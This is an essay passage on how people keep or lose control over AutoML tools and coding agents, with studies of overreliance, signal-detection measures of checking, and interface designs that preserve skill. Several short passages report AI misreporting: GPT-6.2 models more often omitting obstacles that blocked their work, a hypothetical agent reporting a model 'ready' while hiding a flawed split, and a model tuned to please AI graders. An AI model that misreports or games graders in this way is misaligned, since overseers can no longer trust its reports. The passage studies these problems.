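Interviews with AutoML users are more encouraging about how much control people actually have. In *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people in 2022 and found that they worked around their tools' limits. An engineer in finance compared AutoML's credit scores with those of an established model and treated a large difference as a warning. A research manager asked supply-chain experts what a reasonable level of inventory was, then built the answer into the goal the tool optimised. Others did not use AutoML for medical decisions, or used it only to search for hyperparameters.

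*Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found much the same in 16 interviews from 2019 and 2020. Users limited the search to sensible options, prepared the data themselves and built models by hand to compare with the tool's. Six said they went back to manual work for critical projects because they had to be able to justify their choices. One participant could inspect everything the tool did and rated it extremely transparent, but still wouldn't vouch for its models without hands-on experience of how they worked.

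Another of their participants said that his tool detected leakage only when a column had about a 99.99% correlation with the target. This tool would have missed the billing field in the earlier readmission example, because whether the field is filled in correlates with readmission at about 0.97. The participant knew about the limit and structured his data to avoid leakage, but the hospital analyst might assume that a tool with leakage detection had already dealt with it.

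The main weakness of both studies is that they included few or no beginners. All of Sun's participants had at least two years of machine-learning experience, and only two of Xin's were novices. Sun and colleagues observed that users with less expertise relied more on the features the tool provided and were less likely to devise workarounds, and warned of over-reliance. *Fits and Starts* reports that companies still needed considerable human effort to use AutoML, but only eight of its 29 interviewees were actively using it. Together, these interviews are good evidence that skilled people can keep control of an AutoML tool, but much weaker evidence that beginners do.

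They also describe work from before coding agents became common. These users had to prepare a table and often connect several tools by hand, which gave them chances to intervene. A coding agent can do all of that without stopping. Experienced Claude Code users still interrupt their agents, but Anthropic's data don't show whether these users understand the agents' design choices or would change them.

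### Recruiters who believe they decide

Interviews from late 2025 suggest that people can lose control without noticing. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions and that AI only did low-level tasks. Yet they described using it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it determined the criteria and much of the evidence for decisions that people then made.

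One recruiter used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control because she had told the agent what to do and was responsible for the result. But a person can be responsible for a decision without controlling it. She could have changed the agent's instructions, but she would have had little reason to if she never looked at the applicants it rejected.

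A recruitment director described how his team used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item should not have been included, but nobody noticed until they had interviewed candidates without asking about it. The rubric then ranked the candidates inappropriately. AutoML's default metric can similarly shape which model an analyst chooses.

Many of the recruiters also had little say in whether to use AI. Managers gave some of them instructions or targets, and others felt they had to keep up with competitors or with applicants who were using AI. A data scientist whose employer makes AutoML compulsory could lose agency in the same way, even if the tool lets her change every setting.

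Surati and colleagues inferred AI's influence from interviews in which people described their work. They didn't compare hiring decisions made with and without AI, so it is unclear how often AI changed who got a job. A recruiter who carefully reads an AI-written rubric and agrees with it has given up very little control. However, the interviews show that users' own reports are a poor measure of whether they are in control.

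### Whether wider access means more agency

The best argument that delegation *increases* agency is that it lets people do things they couldn't do before. One of Xin's novices, a programme manager in supply chains, valued AutoML because it let business staff use machine learning without hiring consultants. A more rigorous example is the BCG consultants who could barely code but did well on a coding task with ChatGPT. The hospital analyst would probably have no readmission model without AutoML, so the tool hardly took the choice of algorithm away from them.

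*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The analyst doesn't control the depth of the trees but can now phone the patients most likely to return, a goal that used to be out of reach, and most people would accept that trade.

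But people have to achieve the goal reliably, and they need some way to tell whether they have. If the model depends on the billing field, the analyst will have failed to achieve the goal they set, despite seeing an excellent score. The tool will have let them produce a model without giving them much control over readmissions.

Wider access may also affect people differently. Participants in *Fits and Starts* thought AutoML was widening a gap in knowledge about data, even as it let more people build models. This was their opinion and was not measured, but it is consistent with the finding that experts devise more workarounds. Curiosity may narrow the gap for some users. Several of Xin's participants learned about new kinds of model by looking through the tool's search history, though one novice spent so long exploring them that AutoML slowed his project.

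How much agency a newcomer gains therefore depends heavily on how easily they can see failures. Someone who asks a coding agent for a web page that lists tomorrow's appointments can see whether the right appointments appear, and can ask for changes until they do. They gain a lot of control over the page's contents without learning any programming, but not over less visible features such as its security. The analyst using the readmission model gets no such immediate feedback, and so gains less control until someone compares the model's predictions with what happened to the patients.

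## Why people who check still miss bad recommendations

A hospital analyst who reads every monthly report from the AutoML tool may see the follow-up billing code listed and not realise that clerks fill it in only after a patient returns. That analyst would install the same useless model as one who never opened the reports, although the hospital's records would make the first look diligent and the second careless.

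### Not looking and not seeing

A person catches a fault only if they check the faulty recommendation and the check reveals what is wrong. If r is the share of faulty recommendations that they check, and d is the probability that a check finds the fault, the share of faults that escape is

$$1 - r \times d$$

An analyst who checks 90% of faulty models and finds the fault in 80% of those lets 28% of the faulty models through. Most of these (18 of the 28 percentage points) are models that the analyst checked without finding the fault. If the analyst checks only half of the faulty models and finds the fault in 30% of those, 85% get through.

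Checking more often or getting better at spotting faults doesn't help much on its own. If a manager gets the weaker analyst, who detects 30% of the faults in the models they check, to go back to checking 90% of faulty models, the analyst still misses 73% of the faults. If training restores the detection rate to 80% but the analyst still checks only half the time, 60% go undetected. Checks are easier to enforce than skill, but at a 30% detection rate even an analyst who checked everything would miss 70% of the faults.

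The checking rate in the formula is the share of faulty recommendations that people check, which may differ from the share they check overall. An analyst who investigates only models with disappointing scores might check half of all models but almost none of those with data leakage, because leakage raises the score.

### When lost skill makes neglect reasonable

The rule for when a check is worth its cost, p × d × L > c, depends on the same detection rate, d. In the earlier example, 2% of models had a serious fault, finding one saved the hospital $10,000, and a thorough check cost $100. With a detection rate of 0.8, the check is worth $160. If the rate falls to 0.3, the check is worth only $60, so the analyst should stop doing it. The check breaks even at a detection rate of 0.5.

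An analyst who has lost skill and then stops checking may be acting sensibly. Without a check, faults cost the hospital an average of $200 per model. A skilled check reduces the total to $140 ($100 for the check and $40 for the faults it misses), but an unskilled one raises it to $240. A manager who made the unskilled analyst start reading the reports again would cost the hospital another $40 per model, unless the analyst also got better at finding faults.

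Lost skill can therefore lead to less checking even if nobody is lazy or trusts the tool too much. But this reasoning assumes that analysts know their own detection rate. Someone who wrongly believes they still find 80% of faults will keep doing checks that aren't worth the effort, and the hospital will think it is better protected than it is.

### Telling lost skill from excess trust

Two analysts may each miss half of the faults they look at, one by not recognising the warning signs and the other by recognising them but deciding that the tool is probably right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, can distinguish between these two causes.

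The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the checker some degree of suspicion. Faulty recommendations are more suspicious on average, but some good ones look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The checker objects when the suspicion is strong enough to pass a threshold. This produces two rates:

- The **hit rate (H)** is the share of faulty recommendations that the checker objects to. It is the same as the detection rate d if the checker objects to every fault they find.
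- The **false-alarm rate (F)** is the share of good recommendations that the checker objects to.

Sensitivity is how well the checker can tell faulty recommendations from good ones, whatever their threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The symbol d′ (read "d-prime") stands for z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), so it is different from the detection rate, which is the hit rate alone. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A checker who objects to 80% of bad recommendations (hits) and 10% of good ones (false alarms) has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A checker who objects to good and bad recommendations equally often has a d′ of zero.

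The table compares three hypothetical checkers who each examine 1,000 models, of which 20 are faulty.

| Checker | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Faulty models caught | Good models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 |
| Trusting | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 980 |
| Less skilled | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 10 of 20 | 98 of 980 |

The trusting checker and the less skilled one miss the same number of faults, so the escape formula gives the same result for both. But the trusting checker objects to fewer good models, because they can tell good from bad about as well as the skilled checker and need stronger evidence before objecting.

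#### Why the remedies differ

The trusting checker could improve almost immediately without a course on data leakage, which would mostly teach them what they already know. If they objected as readily as the skilled checker, accepting a 10% false-alarm rate, they would catch about 78% of the faults. They might object more readily after seeing examples of the tool's mistakes or learning its true fault rate, or if their manager stopped treating every objection as a delay.

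Telling the less skilled checker to be more suspicious would work badly. To catch 80% of the faults, they would also have to reject about 33% of the good models. They would probably find that their objections were nearly always wrong and stop raising them. They need to learn what a fault looks like or get a better view of the evidence, such as a display of when each field gets its value.

The trusting checker's level of trust may be reasonable. Compared with the skilled checker, they miss six more faults per 1,000 models but raise about 78 fewer false alarms. If each missed fault costs $10,000, this is worthwhile when a false alarm costs more than about $765. The trusting checker's threshold for objecting might be too high if an objection means 20 minutes of extra work, but sensible if it delays the phone calls to patients by a week.

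### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, so any measure of it must include how often a person does each. A single accuracy figure is misleading for the same reason it was for the readmission model. When 2% of recommendations are faulty, someone who accepts everything is right 98% of the time, while the skilled checker is right only about 90%.

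Margondai and colleagues suggest that organisations insert known errors into people's work and measure the share they catch, which is the hit rate. Someone who objects to everything would have a perfect hit rate, so an organisation also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, which requires knowing which of the other recommendations were good.

The test needs many good recommendations. In a set of 20, the less skilled checker would reject about two and the trusting checker none or one, so chance could easily hide the difference. With 100, the expected numbers are ten and two. The test also needs several examples of each kind of fault, because an analyst may reliably spot missing values but miss leakage. People who know they are taking a test will probably object more readily than they would at work, so the test will probably measure their sensitivity better than their usual threshold.

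A low d′ doesn't prove that someone lacks skill, because a tired or hurried expert can also fail to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Repeating the test with plenty of time would help show whether the person lacked knowledge or effort.

The same analysis applies to the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for 19.8% of the mammograms where the suggestion was wrong, but they also departed from 20.3% of the correct suggestions. Because these rates were nearly equal, their d′ was about zero. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 45.5% of the cases with a wrong suggestion and departed from 17.7% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. Experience seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists better at recognising bad suggestions, since the very experienced group was no more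 willing to depart from good ones. The calculation is rough because it counts a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong rating as having missed the fault.

### Whether people improve on AI decisions

If people could reliably tell good advice from bad, a person working with AI should usually do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

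People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

One set of experiments illustrates the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time at both identifying fake hotel reviews and classifying birds.

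| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI would make in every 100 cases. With the hotel reviews, the number of correct answers they made wrong exceeded the number of wrong answers they corrected by four in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, although they didn't test this directly. Their explanation fits the idea that checking requires much of the same skill as doing the work.

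Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Much as in the earlier experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the latest models.

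Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 apparently made little use of good advice. Margondai and colleagues also cite research which found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People can therefore trust AI too little as well as too much, so urging everyone to be more sceptical could do harm.

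These averages don't settle whether the hospital should have a person check its models. They cover a wide range of tasks and mostly measure overall performance, in which a rare fault counts for little. An analyst might slightly worsen the tool's choice of algorithm in most months and still be worth having because they catch one leak. The two meta-analyses suggest limiting the analyst to the parts of the job that the analyst knows more about than the tool does, such as where the data came from. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That was an exploratory comparison between experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

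### Cues that mislead

People who can't judge a recommendation directly look for signs of quality instead. Several of the signs they would most naturally look for also appear in faulty recommendations, and some are stronger there than in good ones.

A leak like the billing field raises the validation score, so an analyst who treats every increase as an improvement will be most confident in the worst model.

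A test can catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. If a coding agent wrongly assumes that each row is a different patient, it may split the data at random and write tests that accept that split. Margondai and colleagues cite estimates that weak tests and leaked solutions inflated AI models' success rates severalfold on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but if he is right, approval from a second AI model would also be weak evidence of quality.

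A fluent explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. The medical students mentioned earlier diagnosed less accurately after reading misleading AI explanations. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the newer one they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people find faults. If an explanation makes every recommendation more convincing, people will accept more good advice and more bad advice. When most of the advice is good, average performance will rise even though people miss more faults.

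Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models nearly always claimed to be 80% to 100% confident, whether or not they were right. In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance.

Margondai and colleagues also cite 2025 research arguing that the usual ways of training and evaluating language models reward confident guessing over admitting uncertainty.

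A direct answer is much better evidence from a model that rarely guesses than from one that often does. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and all their guesses are wrong. If the first model guesses on 60% of the other 20 questions, 12 of its 92 answers are wrong, or 13%. If the second guesses on 5% of them, one of its 81 answers is wrong, or about 1%. A user who sees only the answers can't tell which kind of model they have.

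A user who lets an agent work alone may rely on its summary to find out what went wrong, and so may miss problems the summary omits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company also found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as the older one, according to the company's summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

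Suppose an agent can't open the file that links hospital stays to patients, so it splits the stays at random into training and test sets and reports only that the model is ready. Even a careful reader couldn't find the problem from that report. The user would have to inspect the code or ask how the agent kept each patient's stays together, and to do either they would need to know that having the same patient in both sets is a problem.

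### How sure people are that they can check

People who doubt their own judgement may also defer to the tool even when they have noticed a fault. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants respectively. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%.

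The table shows the share who said they could check whether a solution was correct.

| Problems | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| Difficult | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Complex | 65% | 73% | 59% |

The share who thought they could solve difficult problems on their own also fell, from 90% to 73%. This drop is what we would expect if heavy AI use weakened people's ability to check, or at least their confidence in that ability.

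However, the evidence is weak. The fall from 86% to 68% amounts to about three people, and the researchers did no significance tests. Some participants left between waves and others joined, so the groups may have differed. The study also had no comparison group without AI. Even if confidence really fell, people may have become more realistic after seeing AI make mistakes, as Hümmer and colleagues suggest.

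The study included four mathematical problems with known answers, from finding 20% of 150 to maximising profit under constraints. Reported accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 81%, 67% and finally 48% on the hardest. But these figures measure whether people got the right answer, not whether they could recognise a wrong one. They are also weak evidence of change over time. The first three percentages are consistent with a group of 21 people and the last with a group of 23, so they may not all describe the same people.

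The measures of checking itself are all self-reported, and self-reports can be badly wrong. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If people can misjudge something as concrete as their own speed, they can probably misjudge how many faults they would catch.

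Hümmer and colleagues propose giving people deliberately wrong AI solutions in future studies and recording whether they find the errors. Researchers could measure sensitivity, threshold and confidence together by mixing these with correct solutions and asking people how confident they are in each judgement. Repeating the test over time would show whether people who become less sure of themselves are getting worse at finding faults or only more reluctant to object.

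## Interfaces that keep users deciding and learning

If people lose skill because a tool makes their choices, designers can change the tool so that people still make some of them. Human-in-the-loop designs do this by requiring a person to supply or approve some of the system's decisions, or by letting the person change them. For example, an AutoML tool could prompt the hospital analyst to choose a model before showing its own choice, or let the analyst redirect the search. Researchers have tested such designs mostly in sessions of an hour or less, and have often measured whether people liked or trusted a tool rather than whether they caught its faults.

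### Trust is not the same as skill

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, gave 20 students with machine-learning experience screenshots from an IBM tool that had built four models for deciding on loan applications. Each student reviewed a basic set and a fuller set that added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool had created new columns. Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 with the basic set and 4.1 with the fuller one. Three students would have deployed one of the models after seeing the basic set, compared with 16 after the fuller one.

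The additions gave the students more information about the models without improving them. Some of the extra trust may have been reasonable, because a person who has seen the data has better grounds for a judgement. But the experiment didn't include a model known to be faulty, so it can't show whether the students would have trusted a bad one just as much. The students also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it.

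The same students ranked 27 kinds of information by how much each mattered for trust. Performance scores came first. The meaning of each column, which could alert the analyst to the follow-up billing code, came fourth, and how the tool had split the data came 24th. A tool designed around this ranking would display the analyst's misleading AUC of 0.98 most prominently.

Trust in a recommender, accuracy when using it and skill without it are three different outcomes. Researchers can tell whether trust is deserved only if they include some bad recommendations, and they have to take the recommender away to test whether users have learned anything.

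### Choosing before seeing the recommendation

People who see a recommendation first may never form their own view to compare it with. Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that interrupt quick acceptance of a recommendation at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such prompts with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

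| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three prompts reduced overreliance, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. The prompts didn't differ significantly from each other.

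Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with a prompt also rejected more good advice. The averages imply that they agreed with correct suggestions about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw suggestions immediately. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the prompts seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad as well as making them warier. But if the same percentages held for a tool that is wrong only 2% of the time, a prompt would prevent about four errors in every 1,000 choices and cause about 49. That could still be worthwhile if the prevented errors were serious and the new ones only slightly worse than the tool's choices.

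Users rated the versions that prompted them to think as more complex. They also liked them slightly less on average (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5), but the difference was not statistically significant. People who liked or trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface from satisfaction surveys might reject the safer one.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the prompts helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The difference was clearest when people had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. On the ingredient alone, people low in the trait gained almost as much as the others. The experiment didn't include a later test without AI, so it can't show whether anyone learned to judge meals better.

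### Explanations without an answer

An explanation could in principle teach people what they miss when a tool does their work. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this in three experiments in which people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions: first without help, then with help, and then without it again.

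Improvement here is the share of the possible gain that a person made, so someone who went from 50% correct to 75% scored 0.5. The figures in brackets are for questions where people got no AI help and were told only whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with help | Improvement later, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
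| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation only | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three designs improved people's immediate answers, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced measurable learning. The researchers repeated that experiment with new participants and found the same pattern. They suggest that people given only the explanation had to work out what it implied, whereas those given a recommendation could just accept it.

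The result for people who answered first is surprising, because that design reduces overreliance. Answering first may make people rely more on what they already know without teaching them anything new. In the same experiments, people who answered alone and then saw both the correct result and an explanation did learn, with scores of 0.32 to 0.35, so answering first can be part of an effective lesson. Prompt feedback may have been missing, since participants knew the AI could be wrong but didn't find out whether it was until the whole test was over. The hospital analyst is in a similar position for at least a month after choosing a model.

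These explanations came close to giving the answer away. A person who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat doesn't have to think hard about which meal has more fat. An explanation of how tree depth affects a model would leave far more to work out, and a beginner might not manage it. The simulated AI was also always right, so it is unknown whether people would notice a bad explanation or learn from it. People low in need for cognition again benefited less, and the final test came within minutes.

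#### Explaining the difference from the user's likely choice

Most explanations list reasons for the tool's choice, including reasons the user already knows. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts what a typical layperson would choose and explains why the AI's choice is better.

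Their task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The system scores exercise y for person x as

$$f(x,y) = w^{\top} g(x,y)$$

Here g records how well the exercise suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is the weight given to each of these. The researchers learned one set of weights from an exercise expert's choices and another from laypeople's. The laypeople's weights predict the user's likely choice, and the expert's weights show how it differs from the AI's:

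$$\Delta = w_{\text{expert}} \circ g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - w_{\text{expert}} \circ g(x, y_{\text{lay}})$$

The circle means that the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Positive entries in Δ favour the AI's choice, negative entries favour the layperson's, and the explanation leaves out zeros. For a woman who wanted both strength and flexibility, the explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates was better for flexibility.

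In the experiment, 628 participants did five tasks without AI, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more without AI. People who had contrastive explanations learned significantly more than those who had ordinary ones, and were no less accurate while the AI was available. Explanations that used a randomly chosen alternative seemed to teach less, though the difference was only marginally significant.

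Some participants chose first and then saw the AI's choice contrasted with their own. They learned about as much as those who immediately saw the AI's choice contrasted with the one they were predicted to make, but felt less competent and less autonomous. This counts against the idea that making people decide first protects their motivation.

The AI was wrong in four of the 14 tasks. In those cases it recommended a common layperson's mistake and explained why this was better than another wrong answer, so a contrastive explanation can be persuasive without being correct. It could also hide data leakage. If the recommended model and the analyst's likely choice both depend on the billing field, that field could cancel out of the comparison and would not appear in the explanation.

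### Steering the search

AutoML users can also stay involved by watching the search and changing its direction. *ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) presents an interface that shows how each algorithm has scored so far. Users can open an algorithm to see its main variants, and then see how each numerical setting relates to performance. They can pause the search at any time, exclude an algorithm or narrow a setting's range, and then restart the search.

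This design restores some of the feedback that people lose when a tool returns only its best model. In one case, an expert working with the researchers let the tool test 150 models on an artificial dataset. The best had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.887. He saw that the extra-trees method had done nearly as well in only three attempts, so he limited the tool to that method, and the best score rose to 0.906. He then noticed that one setting, which his rule of thumb put at about 0.3, worked best between 0.7 and 1. After he restricted the search to that range, the score reached 0.922.

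The researchers ran the same tool 20 times without human help, testing 250 models each time, and no run reached 0.92. The expert had reached that score within 210 models and had found that his rule of thumb didn't hold for this dataset. The example illustrates how a person can improve a search, but it involves only one expert and one dataset. He also guided the search with the same cross-validation scores that the tool was optimising, so some of the gain might disappear on new data.

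Wang and colleagues then tested the interface with 13 graduate students who knew some machine learning but had never used AutoML. The students correctly answered 99 of 104 factual questions, such as which algorithm had performed best. Eleven were confident in the model they chose, and three said the tool had helped them understand machine-learning models. But reading the charts correctly doesn't show that the students chose well, and the study had no comparison group or later test without the tool. The researchers considered a comparison with a basic interface unfair because its users wouldn't have had enough information to make informed decisions.

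Steering takes time and some prior knowledge. All 13 students explored the comparison of algorithms, but only seven opened the detailed view of settings. One complained that they could not remember what every hyperparameter meant. A beginner may therefore use only the part of the interface that resembles an ordinary ranking.

### Guided workflows for beginners

Tools for beginners usually reduce the number of decisions users make. *Engineering Trustworthy Automation* (Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz, 2025) introduces NovaClass, a tool that trains models to sort text into categories. The user picks the columns to learn from and the column to predict, and the tool handles everything else, including splitting the data. An AI assistant explains the results and suggests next steps.

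All 24 people who tried NovaClass built working models, even though eight had never trained one before. When asked to find out why another model performed badly, 17 correctly traced the problem to some categories having far fewer examples than others. NovaClass made model building more accessible, but the study didn't test what people could do without it.

Seventeen participants said they would put their model into real use, and ten of these gave a high score as a reason. One of the seven who refused couldn't tell whether the test data was too similar to the training data, and the hospital analyst needs to have the same doubt. Asked whether they understood the performance measures, people who had trained models before gave a median answer of 5 out of 5, while beginners gave 2.5. Many people in both groups followed the instructions to switch on an advanced option and ignored the explanation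 of what it did.

Thys and colleagues recommend that such tools make it hard to fail, so that beginners succeed with their first model and gain confidence. This may well keep people from giving up, but it could also remove the kind of errors that seem to have taught programmers to debug in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

#### A workflow with a leak in it

A newer study, *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster and colleagues, 2026), closely resembles the readmission example. It asked 18 people, most of them with technical training, to plan a model that predicts strokes for a hospital. The data contained several planted faults. One column recorded whether a patient was alive three months after a stroke, so it was blank for everyone who hadn't had one. The researchers also changed the body mass index column so that a missing value always meant a stroke. A user might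 spot the survival column by its name, but would have to compare missing values between patients with and without strokes to find the other leak.

Participants first planned the project with any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then revised their plans with mlguide, a tool where users answer questions about their problem and get a ranking of suitable methods based on evidence from published research. Their average score for choosing and ordering the main steps rose from 5.7 to 7.8. But they didn't do significantly better on questions about specific methods, such as how to clean and split the data or which metric to use.

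The order was the same for everyone, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The quiz score combines six questions, so we can't tell from it how many people noticed the leaking columns. Still, the result suggests that a beginner can produce a more professional-looking plan without getting better at the decisions in it. A manager who reviewed only the list of steps might be falsely reassured.

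In a second test, participants used both an ordinary coding notebook and a visual environment for building workflows by connecting blocks. They found the blocks more enjoyable, but neither tool was significantly less work. The visual environment guides users to split the data before further processing, which prevents some kinds of leakage, but it wouldn't remove a column that already contains the answer.

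Detjen and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where users must justify important choices, as well as feedback aimed at common misconceptions. They haven't tested either.

### Help that fades as skill grows

In teaching, scaffolding is temporary support that lets learners do something they can't yet do alone. An AutoML tool could do the same by first giving a recommendation and an explanation, later giving only the explanation, and eventually letting the analyst choose before it offers any help. Thys and colleagues propose using short proficiency tests to adapt the interface to each user, but they didn't build this into NovaClass. The school tutor described earlier relied on hints, not on gradually removing help, so it isn't evidence that scaffolding of this kind works.

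The hardest part is deciding when to withdraw help. Good results with the tool are weak evidence that a user can work without it. In two of Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people did better with help but showed no measurable learning. The tool would need to test users without help on problems with known answers, such as old hospital tables with documented faults. It would also need to test each skill separately, because an analyst may be ready to choose a metric alone long before they can find a data leak.

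Experience may also be a poor basis for deciding when to withdraw guidance, because more experienced users may benefit most from it. In the stroke study, more experienced participants improved their plans more with mlguide than beginners did, perhaps because they knew enough to use its advice.

People also make more mistakes as help fades, so it is safer to fade it on practice tables than on the model used to choose whom nurses phone. Some help probably should never fade. Experienced researchers miss leaks too, so a warning about a suspicious column is useful to everyone. The user still has to decide what the column means, so the warning takes away less practice than a finished choice would.

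### The case for human-centred AutoML

Two position papers from 2024 argue for keeping people involved for reasons beyond skill. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that AutoML researchers have concentrated on predictive performance and speed and neglected how people use the tools. Their co-authors Hutter and Feurer helped create Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

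Lindauer and colleagues argue that a tool that runs once and returns an answer doesn't suit real projects, because people often discover what they want from a model only after seeing some results. A single score can't capture every goal, and it is doubtful whether fairness can be reduced to a score. People also provide sanity checks, for example by suspecting leakage when a model performs too well. The paper cites research in which users with little machine-learning knowledge overestimated how well they understood a model from an AutoML tool. Lindauer and colleagues would automate the repetitive search for algorithms and settings but make it easier to understand, so that people can concentrate on the data and the purpose of the model.

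In *Visualization and Automation in Data Science*, Rogers, Anastacio and colleagues similarly ask what people *should* automate, not only what they can. Their survey of 11 researchers supports automating some stages more than others. Respondents wanted people to stay closely involved in exploring data and communicating results, but wanted even less human involvement in selecting and training models, which they already considered the stage with the least.

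Existing products seem to offer little of what these papers recommend. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, audited eight AutoML tools on hiring data and found that few gave visible warnings about unfair results. Most didn't let users meaningfully adjust or override decisions that affected fairness, and the tools gave little help finding columns that stand in for a characteristic such as race.

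#### Wasted time and empty clicks

The main objection is that people are slow and expensive. One of Rogers's respondents complained that humans slow down "literally every step". Lindauer and colleagues agree that experts' time is precious and that a tool should use as little of it as possible. They expect combining human knowledge with automated search to cost no more overall, but they offer arguments for this and no measurements.

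The checking rule from earlier can show when an extra step is worthwhile. The benefit depends on how much the step increases the chance of finding a fault, because the user might have found it anyway. With a fault rate of 2% and $10,000 saved for each fault found, a prompt that takes $5 of the analyst's time must raise the detection rate by at least 2.5 percentage points. A well-chosen question could easily do that for a beginner, but for a data scientist who already checks every column, it adds nothing and the hospital loses $5 each time.

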